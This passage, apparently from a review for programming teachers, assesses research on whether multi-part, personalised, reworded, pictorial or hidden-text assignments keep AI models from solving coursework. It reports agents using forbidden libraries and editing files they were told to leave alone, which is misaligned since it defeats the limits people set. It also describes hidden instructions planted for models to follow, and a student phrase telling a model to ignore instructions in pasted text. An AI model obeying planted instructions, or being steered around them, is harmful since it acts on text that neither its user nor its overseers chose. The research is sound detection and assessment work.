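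Two cautions apply to the absolute scores. Jin and colleagues warn that some of the original tests check details that the bug reports never mention, so an agent could fail without making a real mistake. They also set the models to a medium level of reasoning and stopped each repair after 30 minutes. *SWE-Chain* (2026) also asked agents to carry their own changes forward, through successive upgrades of 12 software packages. Nine combinations of model and agent software completed 44.8% of the work on average. That average alone does not show how much of the shortfall came from the agents' earlier changes.

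### Four causes, and what remains when a student splits the task

The experiments point to four reasons why a model may fail a combined task: more chances to make a mistake, interactions between parts, less reasoning for each part, and unannounced parts. The differences matter to a teacher because a student can remove some of these difficulties by giving the model one part at a time. If the parts are numbered, the student needs little understanding to do this. The student pastes part one, runs the result, opens a new conversation, and pastes part two with the code so far.

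| Cause | Best evidence | With one part at a time |
|---|---|---|
| More chances to fail | The p^N formula, which nearly matches Qwen3.5-9B's repairs | Shrinks if the student can test each part |
| Parts that interact | Contracts in chained proofs; later repairs on faulty earlier code | Partly remains |
| Less reasoning for each part | Claude Opus 5 and the open models on joined questions | Disappears in a new conversation |
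| Parts not announced | Bug repair from a list of failing tests | Absent if the assignment describes its parts |

Splitting a task does not change p, but it makes retries more useful. Suppose a task has three parts, each with p = 0.82, and the student gets two independent attempts. If the student submits the whole program twice, the chance that at least one version is fully correct is 1 − (1 − 0.82³)² = 0.80. If the student can test each part and retry only those that fail, each part succeeds with probability 1 − 0.18² = 0.97, and all three do with probability 0.91. This requires a test for each part, because the student can't tell which part to retry when the autograder reports only a pass or fail for the whole submission.

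Reduced reasoning is the easiest of the four to avoid. Li and colleagues used unrelated questions, listed every question in the prompt, and scored each answer separately. Reduced reasoning per question is therefore the most likely reason for the loss, and a student can avoid it by asking one question at a time.

Interaction between parts is harder to remove by splitting the task. In the line-numbering exercise, a model given only part A will discard the blank lines, and part B will then use the wrong numbers. The model can still correct this if it receives the old code with part B and a test fails. Splitting can even make the task harder for the model, because a model given both parts from the start could plan for them. A teacher who wants a combined task to be more than a set of separate exercises should therefore look for parts where the obvious solution to one breaks another. Such tasks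 are also harder for students, but learning to foresee these conflicts is a reasonable aim for a programming course.

Agents struggle with parts of a task that they are not told about. In *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents a large body of code without bug reports and required them to find the faults as well as repair them. They describe a "substantial gap" between this and repairing reported bugs, although the repairs in their tasks also interact, so the gap is not due to missing descriptions alone. An ordinary assignment cannot make much use of this effect, because students need to know what they have to do, but a debugging exercise can, because its purpose is for students to find the faults.

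None of the experiments gave a model the same programming task both whole and in parts, with the kind of feedback a student gets. The single-bug results in *CodeWalk* come closest. GPT-5.6-Sol repaired every bug when given them one at a time, but nobody checked whether those repairs would work together in one program.

### Models not yet tested

None of these studies tested the strongest models that students could use at the end of 2026. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 and a small Qwen model, but no Claude or Gemini model. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 on only one collection of questions. The newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in *ChainSWE* were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 could score better on every measure, and nobody knows whether the gap between single and combined problems has also narrowed.

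Some evidence suggests that training can reduce this difficulty. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at repair tasks. Training on single bugs alone raised its success on new pairs from 18.3% to 42.7%, and adding pairs and triples raised it further to 52.4%. Success on triples improved much less, from 7.4% to 12.5%. Since a program can generate such tasks at almost no cost, AI companies could train on far more than the few hundred used in this experiment.

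## Do multi-part and interconnected course assignments keep models out?

The benchmarks on combined problems join existing tasks that were not designed to go together. In a course assignment, the teacher plans the parts around a lesson, supplies starter code, refers to earlier weeks and often gives credit for unfinished work. Any of these features can make the assignment harder or easier for a model. Few researchers have tested models on whole assignments, and the best-known claim that connected assignments resist models is based only on students' grades.

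### Short and long problems at Arizona

Salim, Yang and colleagues at the University of Arizona made an early comparison in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*. They divided assignments from the university's CS1 and CS2 courses into 84 short and 22 long problems. A short problem requires one clearly specified function or class. A long problem requires several that depend on each other, or leaves their number to the student. The researchers scored each answer by the percentage of the instructors' tests it passed. On CS2 problems, the five models did as follows:

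| | Short: average score | Short: fully solved (of 64) | Long: average score | Long: fully solved (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 51.5% | 24 | 27.0% | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 50.1% | 23 | 25.3% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41.6% | 17 | 8.3% | 1 |
| Code Llama | 16.1% | 5 | 0.8% | 1 |
| CodeRL | 12.5% | 3 | 0% | 0 |

Code Llama's 0.8% is probably a misprint, since one full solution among twelve problems gives an average of at least 8.3%.

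Salim and colleagues conclude that models struggle when functions and classes have to interact, but their results can be explained without an effect of interaction. Copilot fully solved 37.5% of the short problems, so the p^N formula predicts that it would solve both problems in 14% of unrelated pairs. It solved 17% of the long problems. For GPT-3.5, the formula predicts 7%, and the measured rate was 8%. There were only twelve long problems, so one more solution would raise the rate by eight points, and these results could hide a moderate effect.

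The two groups also differed in how much a model may have had to guess. The paper's example of a short problem defines a measure of similarity between two sets with a formula, explains how to handle empty sets and lists three results. Its example of a long problem requires two functions for a board game. One takes a board and a move and returns the new board. The other does the same for a board written as ones and zeros, after converting it to the student's own format. The problem as printed doesn't explain what a move does, but the sample results suggest that one peg jumps over another into an empty hole, as in peg solitaire. If the models received only this passage, they had to infer the rule from the samples, which is a different difficulty from making two functions work together.

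Copilot's scores are also hard to compare with those of the other models. The researchers kept the best of up to ten Copilot answers to each problem, so a student who accepted its first suggestion would have done worse. They also used a different procedure for long problems than for short ones.

No model fully solved any of the CS1 problems, although CS1 was the easier course. Salim and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with exact output formats, required names, and information given as pictures or as drawings made of text characters, which appeared in 60% of the CS1 problems. GPT-3.5 also refused to answer two short and five long problems on grounds of academic integrity. GPT-4, which the researchers tested later, refused none. It averaged 15.7% on short CS1 problems and 13.1% on long ones, so length made almost no difference where presentation was the main obstacle. On CS2,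 it averaged 56.1% on short problems and 23.6% on long ones. All these models are now several generations old.

### Complete assignments from a public collection

McDanel and Novak gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet whole assignments from Nifty Assignments, a collection that computing teachers present at the annual SIGCSE conference and share for others to reuse. Claude Sonnet consistently did best, but every model's results varied a good deal from one assignment to the next, and assignments with visual elements were hard for all three.

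Starter code and test cases raised the scores of the stronger models. When a student includes the existing code in the prompt, the model no longer has to guess names, file structure or formats, which caused many of the failures at Arizona. Missing code did stop ChatGPT on two of the Munich exercises, but teachers who add starter code so that a pasted answer will not fit hinder only the students who leave that code out of the prompt.

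The models often failed to follow requirements and wrote programs with subtle mistakes. *Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (2025) reports a similar problem in later courses. Models usually identified the algorithm an assignment called for, but had difficulty adapting it to the assignment's constraints and tended to write a popular method instead. The paper recommends that teachers set variations on known algorithms. An assignment with many parts can include many such variations, and a student who does not read the specification closely will not notice which ones the model missed.

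One strategy McDanel and Novak propose is to give students less freedom in how they solve the problem. The Dafny experiment in Porto followed this strategy, but all the students still passed with the model's help. More recently, Kaltchenko and Tiwana also tested complete assignments and found that ChatGPT could solve every quantum-programming assignment they tried.

### Ding's argument for connected problems

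The most explicit case for interconnection comes from Ding (2025), in *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems*. Ding teaches data science and makes two claims, which the paper presents as theorems:

- An assessment in which the output of each problem is the input of the next resists AI better than the same problems set independently.
- When students have AI, a project with a fixed problem and a definite test of success measures their competence more reliably than one in which they choose the problem.

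The "proofs" are arguments based on other people's findings about language models. For the first claim, Ding reasons that a model must solve all the earlier problems before a later one. This requires many steps of reasoning, and the accumulated material may exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Linked steps and limited context windows are both smaller obstacles than they sound. A student or an agent can save the cleaned dataset from step one and treat step two as a new request. This turns the chain back into separate problems, although a mistake in an early file will carry over. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, far more than a typical assignment contains, and agents open only the files they need.

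The second claim assumes that a model given a free choice will pick something familiar. Asked to analyse any dataset, it may choose one whose standard analysis appeared many times in its training data. Ding would instead assign a particular dataset and require, for example, a score above 90% on data the students have not seen. This prevents students from choosing an easy problem. But if they can check the score before submitting, it also gives a coding agent a clear target, and the agent can keep changing its program until it passes.

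Ding compared grades from three data science courses, one of which ran twice:

| | Students | Average on homework and quizzes | Average on the project or exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2024 | 34 | 93.29 | 91.47 (open project) |
| Data Mining, autumn 2024 | 41 | 94.15 | 92.68 (open project) |
| Python for Data Science and AI, spring 2025 | 41 | 90.64 | 62.82 (supervised exams) |
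| Predictive Analytics, autumn 2025 | 22 | 92.73 | 89.66 (connected project) |

The largest gap, 27.82 points, is in the Python course, where students could use AI for homework and quizzes but not in the exams. On the quizzes, 37 of the 41 students scored at least 90, but only two did in the exams. Ding calls this an "AI inflation effect". AI may well explain much of it, but students usually do worse in timed exams than on homework, and the paper has no comparable class from before ChatGPT to show how large the gap would have been without AI. Ding also accepts that the exams may have tested speed and memory. The gap concerns homework and exams, so it is not evidence about connected projects.

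In the two Predictive Analytics classes, students with the connected project scored 3.07 points lower on it than on their homework and quizzes, while those with the open project scored 1.82 points lower. The difference between the classes was not statistically significant. The classes had different students and were taught a year apart, and newer models had come out in between.

Ding puts more weight on the spread of the marks, which was wider for the connected project (a standard deviation of 21.93, against 16.83). Ding takes this as a sign that the project separated stronger students from weaker ones because they could not simply hand each step to an AI. There are simpler explanations. The 2025 class also had more varied marks on homework and quizzes (15.67, against 12.45). And in a class of 22, one student can greatly change the standard deviation. If 21 students had scored 94 and one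 had scored zero for submitting nothing, the average would be close to Ding's and the standard deviation would be about 20.

The Python course had a connected project as well as exams, but the correlations between marks leave it unclear whether the project limited AI use. Project marks followed the average of homework and quizzes very closely (r = 0.954). Ding reads this as evidence that both measured the same skills, with the project leaving less room for AI. But the marks would also agree if students used AI for both the homework and the project. If the project had been a better measure of what students could do alone, its marks should have followed the exam marks much more closely than the homework marks did. Its correlation with the exams was 0.752, barely higher than the 0.726 for homework and quizzes.

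Ding never gave the assignments to a model, and the paper's six-step design procedure doesn't include doing so. Teachers map a workflow, make each stage depend on the last, narrow the choice of solutions, add checkpoints, include difficulties specific to the field, and try the assignment on a class, looking at correlations, spread and time spent. The checkpoints may work against the dependencies, because a student can use the test after each stage to see which stage to send back to the model. They are still worth having because they keep an honest student from building for days on a faulty first step.

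### One assignment with separate parts and with shared data

An invented assignment shows what dependence between parts asks of a student who relies on a model. The class has to write a small program for booking rooms. In the version with separate parts, the teacher specifies three functions and fixes the format of a booking:

1. `read(line)` turns a line such as `B12 09:00 10:30` into a room, a start time and an end time.
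2. `clash(a, b)` reports whether two bookings overlap.
3. `total(bookings)` adds up the booked time for each room.

Each function can pass its tests without the other two, so a student could ask three chatbots for one function each, paste the answers into a file and submit it.

In the connected version, the student decides how to store the bookings, and all three functions have to use the same store:

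1. `book(room, start, end)` adds a booking unless it clashes with another in the same room.
2. `undo()` reverses the latest change.
3. `close(room)` cancels all the bookings for a room.

A student who pastes only the first two parts might receive this:

```
rooms = {}      # each room and its list of bookings
order = []      # rooms in the order of booking

def book(room, start, end):
    times = rooms.setdefault(room, [])
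    if any(start < e and s < end for s, e in times):
        return False
    times.append((start, end))
    order.append(room)
    return True

def undo():
    if order:
        rooms[order.pop()].pop()
```

The program is correct so far. To undo the latest change, it looks up which room was booked last and removes that room's newest booking. The student then pastes part three into a new conversation, explains that the bookings are in a dictionary called `rooms`, and gets an equally reasonable answer:

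```
def close(room):
    rooms.pop(room, None)
```

Suppose someone books room A, books room B, closes room A and calls `undo()`. The program should restore A's booking, but it deletes B's, because `order` records only bookings and B's was the last. Python reports no error, so the student has no message to paste back. A common fix is to save a copy of the whole store before every change and have `undo()` restore the latest copy. This means rewriting part two and adding a line to part one, although both had passed their own tests.

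| | Separate parts | Shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, whole assignment in one paste | Paste once and save the answer | The same, and the model can plan for all three functions |
| Chatbot, one part at a time | Paste three times and join the answers | Bring the earlier code each time, test the parts together, and describe a wrong result |
| Coding agent | Ask once | Ask once; the agent needs a test that mixes the operations, which it can write itself |

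Splitting up an assignment helps when its parts are unrelated, but the connected version is hardest for a student who splits it up. Nobody has to split this one, because the whole text fits in a short message. A current chatbot would very likely get it right, or correct it once the autograder reported that room A's booking was missing. In an assignment with twenty files, a chatbot user has to decide which files matter, copy changes back and forth and keep the versions consistent, though an agent does all of this by itself.

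*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) shows that a novice with an agent can complete a small project without an expert's understanding. In the experiment, 54 computer science students built a web version of a game based on noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general advice on syntax, so they had to write the code or adapt generic examples. Among the students with the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well. The chatbot was more restricted than the ones students normally use, so the experiment does not show how an ordinary chatbot would compare.

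### Course projects given to agents

In *ProjDevBench*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much larger coursework. From about 2,800 problems on a platform used in undergraduate teaching, they selected 20 projects, mostly in C++, including interpreters for small languages, a bookshop system and a train-ticket system. Agents worked without human help and had 2 to 18 submissions per project, depending on its complexity. The best score counted, with 80% of it for passing tests and 20% for a review of the code.

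The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5, averaged 77.85 out of 100. The paper also reports that 27.38% of all the agents' submissions were accepted. Many of those submissions were early attempts, so this figure is not the share of projects the agents completed. The averages for the platform's students, 31 to 59 per project, include early attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the agents' scores.

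The agents generally found projects with some code supplied easier than projects from scratch. On the tests alone, Codex with GPT-5 scored 79.24 with supplied code and 69.22 without it, while GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.10 and 36.63. The two groups contained different projects, so the missing code may not account for the whole difference, but the direction matches McDanel and Novak's finding about starter code.

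The size of a project was a poor guide to how well agents did. For six of the projects, these are the average scores of several models working in the Claude Code agent, next to the size of the solutions that people had written:

| | Average lines of code | Files | Agents' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority queue | 77 | 1 | 99.1 |
| File storage with a search tree | 3,139 | 11 | 97.9 |
| BASIC interpreter | 751 | 17 | 77.4 |
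| Memory-allocation exercise | 111 | 4 | 34.0 |
| Train-ticket system | 4,204 | 20 | 23.3 |
| Scheme interpreter | 692 | 13 | 20.4 |

Across all 20 projects, the score did not correlate statistically significantly with the number of lines or the number of files. Longer projects tended to score somewhat lower, but with so few projects this could be chance. A teacher therefore can't count on stopping an agent just by making an assignment longer.

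Some of the failures did come from the connections between parts. One project was a scoreboard for programming contests that hides late results and then reveals them one by one. Agents re-sorted all the teams after each reveal, which was correct but too slow. The intended solution stores the teams in a structure that stays sorted when one team moves, so students have to plan for the reveals when they choose how to store the ranking. In the train-ticket system, every agent wrote the code for managing users and looking up trains but left out the code for managing seats. Lu and colleagues also found agents using forbidden libraries and changing files they had been told to leave alone. These results support the idea that requirements get lost in long specifications, at least for the late-2025 models in the study. But a student who compares the program with the specification can point out a missing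 part to the agent in one sentence, without knowing how to write it.

The course in Brazil that Pinto and colleagues studied required students to use agents, so its projects show what students can now hand in after a week. The 18 applications had a median length of 11,115 lines, and the longest had more than 200,000. By comparison, CS2 students at Arizona were learning to write programs of 100 to 300 lines. The Brazilian study did not test how well the applications worked, but 55% of the students surveyed did not believe they could fix an error without help, and 52% did not believe they could write tests. Many would have had trouble finding the kind of fault that appeared in the room-booking program.

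### A project that students must divide first

At the July 2026 workshop on computing assessment, an instructor described an advanced programming course that used interdependence without trying to keep models out. Akbar and colleagues report that the instructor had noticed that models handled two closely linked concerns poorly. The course therefore set a semester-long project that a single well-written request would not solve. Students had to divide the work before they could delegate any of it to a model.

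The project was a scaled-down version of a commercial system that about a hundred programmers had built in about a year. Students received about half of it, in three segments that covered how data moves between a database, an API (an interface through which programs exchange data) and the screen. The instructor deliberately assigned more than they could finish and expected them to use AI, which they had to disclose and cite. Each class spent ten minutes negotiating what to cut, provided that the remaining parts worked together as one system. This forced students to think about dependencies, since they could not drop a part that another part needed.

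The instructor came to think that the course had really been teaching problem decomposition. Two teams continued their projects into the next semester without credit, which suggests that at least some students cared about the work. But the workshop recorded practice and did not measure results, so it offers no comparison with the separate assignments that the project replaced, and the weakness in models is one instructor's observation. Coding agents can also plan and divide a task. If they become good enough at this for a project of this size, students could delegate the decomposition too, and the project would then teach it only to those who chose to do it themselves or had to defend their choices in class.

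## Do personalised data, altered wording, pictures or hidden text keep models out?

The designs described so far change the program students have to write, but a teacher can instead change only how the task is presented. Each student might receive different numbers, text with a few altered letters, a picture in place of a paragraph, or a page with invisible instructions. These changes take less work than a new project, and honest students still solve much the same problem. But they don't make the programming harder, so they can stop only a model that misreads the task or doesn't receive all of it.

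### Personalised quantum circuits

Kaltchenko and Tiwana tried to write homework that ChatGPT could not complete, and reported that they had failed. They wrote three assignments for an undergraduate course in quantum software, where students build circuits with Qiskit. A quantum circuit applies a series of operations to quantum bits and then measures them, which gives a string of zeros and ones. Programs usually run a circuit many times and count how often each string appears.

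A seed, a number derived from an identifier, determined the details of each student's version:

- In the first assignment, students prepared a given string of bits, flipped some of them and measured them in a given order.
- The second applied the quantum Fourier transform, a building block of many quantum algorithms, and then its inverse, to recover the input.
- For the third, students built a function from a personal pattern of bits and used the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm to tell whether it was constant or returned 0 and 1 equally often.

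Kaltchenko and Tiwana deliberately made the order of measurement a trap. Suppose a student flips the second bit of 1100 to get 1000. If the assignment requires the reverse order, the right answer is 0001, but a program that keeps the original order prints 1000. They avoided results such as 1001, which read the same both ways and would hide the mistake.

Students also had to run their circuits on a simulator, save the results in an exact format and write short reflections. The grader recreated each student's version from the seed and compared the submission with a reference that students never saw.

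Kaltchenko and Tiwana then gave ChatGPT one fixed version of each assignment, in 50 separate sessions per assignment. All 150 sessions produced a submission that ran and passed, so R was 0 for all three assignments. They kept complete records of nine sessions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In eight of these, the program first stopped because a package for drawing circuits was missing. One follow-up solved the problem, and nobody had to correct the quantum logic.

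Each layer of protection had a weakness:

| Layer | Why it did not stop ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Personal seed | The assignment showed how the seed determined the circuit, so ChatGPT could follow the same rules |
| Unusual measurement order | The order was an explicit rule |
| Running the circuit | ChatGPT could work out the ideal result in advance, and the student only had to run the code |
| Hidden reference | The visible text contained everything needed to derive the same answer |
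| Exact output format | ChatGPT filled in the format it was given |
| Reflections | ChatGPT wrote them, and the grader checked only whether they were there or long enough |

The second assignment's output was especially easy to predict. An inverse transform undoes the transform before it, so the output had to equal the input, and the notebook supplied the code for both steps. The graders also compared results without checking every circuit, so some of the 150 submissions could have contained a faulty circuit and still given the right answers. A stricter grader might have rejected those submissions.

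Before these trials, Kaltchenko and Tiwana had hoped that requiring real quantum computers would better prevent pasted answers. Real devices make errors, so ChatGPT cannot predict the exact counts before someone runs the circuit. In their early tests on IBM machines, however, the expected string still made up 71%, 91% and 84% of the results for three circuits, so the answer remained obvious. ChatGPT wrote or helped write the code, a person ran it, and ChatGPT could then explain the output. A record from the machine shows only that someone ran the circuit, so a student could submit one without understanding it.

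Kaltchenko and Tiwana tested only one version of each assignment, so the 50 repetitions show that ChatGPT solved that version consistently, but not that it would solve every other version. Nothing in the assignments suggests that a different seed would be harder, though. The researchers also did not test the assignments with single layers removed, but ChatGPT never failed, so there was no resistance to attribute to any layer.

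### New numbers and new problems

Kaltchenko and Tiwana's main explanation is that the seeds changed the parameters of the task but not its structure. An invented exercise shows the difference. A car park charges by the minute after a free period, and each student's seed sets the price and the length of the free period. One student's car park charges 3 cents a minute after 20 free minutes, and another's charges 4 cents after 15. A stay of 95 minutes costs 225 cents in the first and 320 in the second, but the same function calculates both:

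```
def fee(minutes, price, free):
    return max(0, minutes - free) * price
```

The personal values stop students from copying each other's answers, but students can still copy this function or have a model write it.

If the car park also charges no more than 1,000 cents per calendar day, the program needs the start and end times of the stay, not just its length. It has to split the stay at midnight and apply the limit to each day separately. This changes the program's structure, because no choice of price or free period makes the old function correct.

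A structural change requires a model to write different code, but that code may not be difficult. Splitting a time period at midnight, for example, is a common task that a current model would probably manage. Kaltchenko and Tiwana recommend structural changes mainly as a supervised check, in which a student who has handed in one program must adapt to a new problem.

Varying the structure for every student also takes the teacher more work. A short script can generate a thousand different prices, but the teacher has to write a reference solution and tests for each new rule. The rules are hard to make equally difficult, so some students would get an easier assignment than others.

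### Altered wording at Arizona

*Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*, the 2024 University of Arizona study, contains the most detailed test of altered wording. Salim and colleagues tried ten ways of changing an assignment's text, which they call perturbations. They chose which words to change by calculating how strongly each word influenced the answer of a smaller model, CodeRL.

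In one example, removing five characters from an assignment lowered the scores of four models from 100% to 0%. Among other things, the change turned the function name `grid_get_height(grid)` into `gri_ge_heigt(grd)`. The drop may be partly because the autograder cannot find the function it is meant to test if a model uses the misspelt name. A student who saw the resulting error could fix the name in seconds.

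The researchers measured the effect of each change by its efficacy:

Efficacy = max{0, 100 × (S₀ − S₁) / S₀}

S₀ is the model's score on the original text and S₁ is its score on the altered one. If the score falls from 70% to 40%, the efficacy is 100 × 30/70, or about 43. The same 30-point fall from 100% gives an efficacy of only 30.

The formula counts any improvement in a model's score as zero, which inflates the averages. Suppose a change has no real effect, but by chance a model's score falls from 60% to 50% on one problem and rises from 60% to 70% on another. The efficacies are 17 and 0, so the average is above 8.

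These are the average efficacies for two of the models, and for students who used ChatGPT in a later experiment:

| Change to the text | GPT-3.5 | GitHub Copilot | Students with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters removed from key words | 22.4 | 25.2 | 6.7 |
| Lookalike letters in key words | 18.5 | 14.8 | 18.1 |
| Key words removed | 17.8 | 43.8 | 0 |
| One key word replaced by a synonym | 23.8 | 26.8 | not tested |
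| Sentences rephrased | 17.4 | 21.9 | 0 |
| Sentences removed | 30.7 | 60.9 | 10.0 |
| Lookalike letters throughout | 33.2 | 47.4 | 31.3 |
| Names replaced by random words | 18.7 | 9.1 | 15.9 |
| Best change for each problem | 91.2 | 80.0 | 76.7 |

Replacing letters with lookalikes, such as à for a and ċ for c, leaves the text readable, if odd. Removing words or sentences takes away information that students need too, and a model's failure on the incomplete text does not show that it is weak at programming. For the student experiment, the researchers therefore put the removed text back as small images, which people can read but which are lost when they copy the text.

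Thirty students who had already passed the courses each had a week to solve three assignments, and they had to use ChatGPT. Nearly all used GPT-3.5, and the researchers excluded the one who used GPT-4. The students' solutions to assignments with the original text averaged 71.3%.

The study's best-known result, a 77% reduction in average correctness, counts only the most effective change for each of the six assignments, chosen after the results were in. That reduction would bring the average score from 71% down to about 17%, but to achieve it a teacher would have to know in advance which change would work best on each problem. Some altered versions had as few as three students, so part of each "best" result is probably luck. No single technique had an efficacy above 32, and the average over all the altered assignments was about 15, which corresponds to a fall from 71% to about 61%.

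Students noticed something odd in 49 of 72 altered assignments. Average efficacy was about the same whether they noticed (15) or not (15.4). In 32 of the 49 cases, they relied on ChatGPT to cope with the strange text. Lookalike letters throughout the text were the most effective single change, even though students noticed them in 14 of 16 cases. Efficacy fell to zero when students rewrote the faulty or missing code themselves, but that required them to do some programming.

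### Damaged text and newer models

Salim and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 1,113 altered prompts, and GPT-4 did better on 281 and worse on 107. Nobody seems to have repeated the full programming experiment with 2026 models, but two later studies tested similar changes.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, found that ChatGPT and Gemini usually repaired lookalike letters and missing words without difficulty. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from a well-known question about rational and irrational numbers, the models put it back and proved the textbook statement. The models succeeded even when lookalikes replaced nearly every letter and the text was hard for people to read.

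The researchers then exploited this habit by making a small change to a familiar problem and writing the changed part with a lookalike that the models did not recognise. In one problem, they replaced an 8-gallon jug with a 6-gallon one, writing the 6 as an unusual character that resembles it. Gemini still started with an 8-gallon jug because the textbook version does. Alexander and colleagues report making the models fail on all 69 text-only questions from a discrete mathematics course. They adjusted each question until the answer was wrong, which took an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini.

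This defence is still easy to get around. A student who compares the answer with the question will see the wrong number and can fix it by retyping one digit. In one example, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that some symbols had not displayed correctly. Some wrong answers were also nearly right. In another problem, ChatGPT proved that the product of x and y is irrational when the question was about 7x and y, and almost the same proof covers both.

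The trick also needs a famous original for the model to fall back on. A newly written programming problem has no such original, and a teacher who reuses a standard problem probably supplies sample tests, which would expose the wrong number.

In the other study, *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) added invisible characters after every visible one, which breaks words into single letters separated by noise. With three invisible characters after each visible one, the score of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, on 100 contest programming problems fell from 60.8 to 40.8. The accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on school mathematics problems fell from 95.6% to 2.2%.

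Lighter noise reduced accuracy less. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B still solved 57.5% of the mathematics problems, and 72.8% when prompted to clean up the text first. A short script can delete all such characters, so a coding agent could restore the original text before starting work.

### Problems set as pictures

All three models that McDanel and Novak tested on complete assignments had trouble with visual elements. But pictures differ a good deal in what a model must interpret. Some contain only text, while others show shapes or connections that are hard to describe in writing.

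Parsons problems belong mostly to the first kind. Students put scrambled lines of code in the right order and sometimes leave out extra lines. Teachers had hoped these exercises would discourage pasting because the movable blocks are awkward to copy. In *More Robots are Coming*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2023) gave two models that accept images screenshots of six such problems, each shown in the style of four teaching tools, and tried each version five times.

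GPT-4V was correct in 116 of 120 attempts (96.7%), and Bard in 69.2%. All four of GPT-4V's mistakes were on the same problem, where it rewrote a line of code instead of using it as given. Bard did worst with the most cluttered screen design, which has small type, several windows and many buttons.

These results depended on a prompt that explained what a Parsons problem is and warned that some lines might not belong. When the researchers had simply asked for a solution to the problem in the image, GPT-4V succeeded only about half the time. However, they counted only the model's first answer, and noted that a follow-up request could reduce refusals and improve results.

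Members of the same group then tested models on pictures that are not just text. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Gutierrez, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a program to draw small trees and graphs, which are diagrams of numbered points connected by lines. The 9,072 tasks required models to list the connections or visit the points in a particular order. GPT-4o got 87.6% right for trees but only 44.7% for graphs. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best result for graphs, 56.2%, although no diagram had more than nine points.

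Exact drawings are harder still. *TurtleAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) tested models on turtle graphics, in which a program steers a pen across the screen with commands such as "forward" and "turn left". Each model was given a picture and had to write Python code to draw it. Differences in size, position and line width were ignored. OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 40.2% of 102 real exercises for children in grades 3 to 6. Most of the more than 20 models tested, including GPT-5, solved less than 30%. All of them did worst on spirals, because each step depends on the one before.

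For o3, this gives an R of about 0.6 in a single attempt, which is high for exercises meant for children. But o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and the models could not view their drawings. An agent could run its program, compare the drawing with the original and adjust the angles, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

Putting ordinary text into an image no longer does much to keep models out. *AI-Resistant Pedagogy*, a University of Nebraska–Lincoln guide for teachers, says this early practice has stopped working. Pictures also exclude some students. A blind student needs a written description, and if the description is complete enough to solve the problem, another student can paste it into a model.

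### Instructions that only a model should notice

When students paste an assignment into a language model, they also copy any hidden text, such as white letters on a white background. A teacher can use this text to make the model give a wrong answer or include a marker that shows the student used it.

A mark is useful as evidence that someone pasted the text, but only if the model follows the hidden instruction. It does not make the assignment more resistant, because the model still solves the task. R stays the same unless the teacher rejects the submission.

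Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tested how often models follow hidden instructions. In four short coding and essay assignments, they used invisible characters to tell the model to add a reminder about academic honesty and a fixed code phrase. In tests up to the end of July 2026, versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok added the phrase every time, while GPT-5 never did. The researchers think OpenAI removes such characters before they reach the model.

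In August they tested newer models, and the results had already changed. Claude Opus 5 did not follow the instruction and warned the user that the message contained hidden text, so a student would learn about the trap at once. GPT-5.6 Sol left no mark. Three other models followed the instruction every time, until the researchers added a sentence that a suspicious student might write:

| What the student does | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
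|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes the assignment only | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Asks for an answer with no extra lines | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Tells the model to ignore instructions in the pasted text | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 6 |
| Has the model restate the task, then pastes that into a new chat | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The figures measure how often the mark appeared. One sentence was enough to remove it in most cases, but on the two larger models the student had to suspect hidden text first. Aiersilan and colleagues argue that teachers should announce that they check submissions this way, because a secret trap is ethically questionable and the announcement deters cheating. They accept that it also tells students what to look for, and they have not tested either effect on a class.

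A missing mark doesn't prove that the student worked without a model, since they may have used GPT-5 or retyped the task. A mark is stronger evidence, but Aiersilan and colleagues recommend treating it as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof of misconduct.

Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DoPE*, altered whole exam files so that the text a program extracts differs from the text on the screen. A model therefore receives a different question from the one students see. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and two Claude 4.5 models on exams with multiple-choice, true-or-false and long written questions. With the best version for each model, an average of 96.3% of attempts ended in a refusal or an unusable answer.

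This is much stronger than anything in the Arizona study, but it depends on the student uploading the file. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that screenshots largely defeat the method, because they show the model what the student sees. Retyping defeats it completely and took about 18 minutes for 20 questions. The tests did not include programming projects, for which students normally need text and code they can copy.

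Shekhar and colleagues also used the altered questions to detect students who had relied on a model. Their system caught 91.4% of AI-assisted submissions but wrongly flagged 8.7% of the others. In a class of 100 honest students, it would flag about nine, so they reject automatic penalties.

### Honest students who find the hidden text

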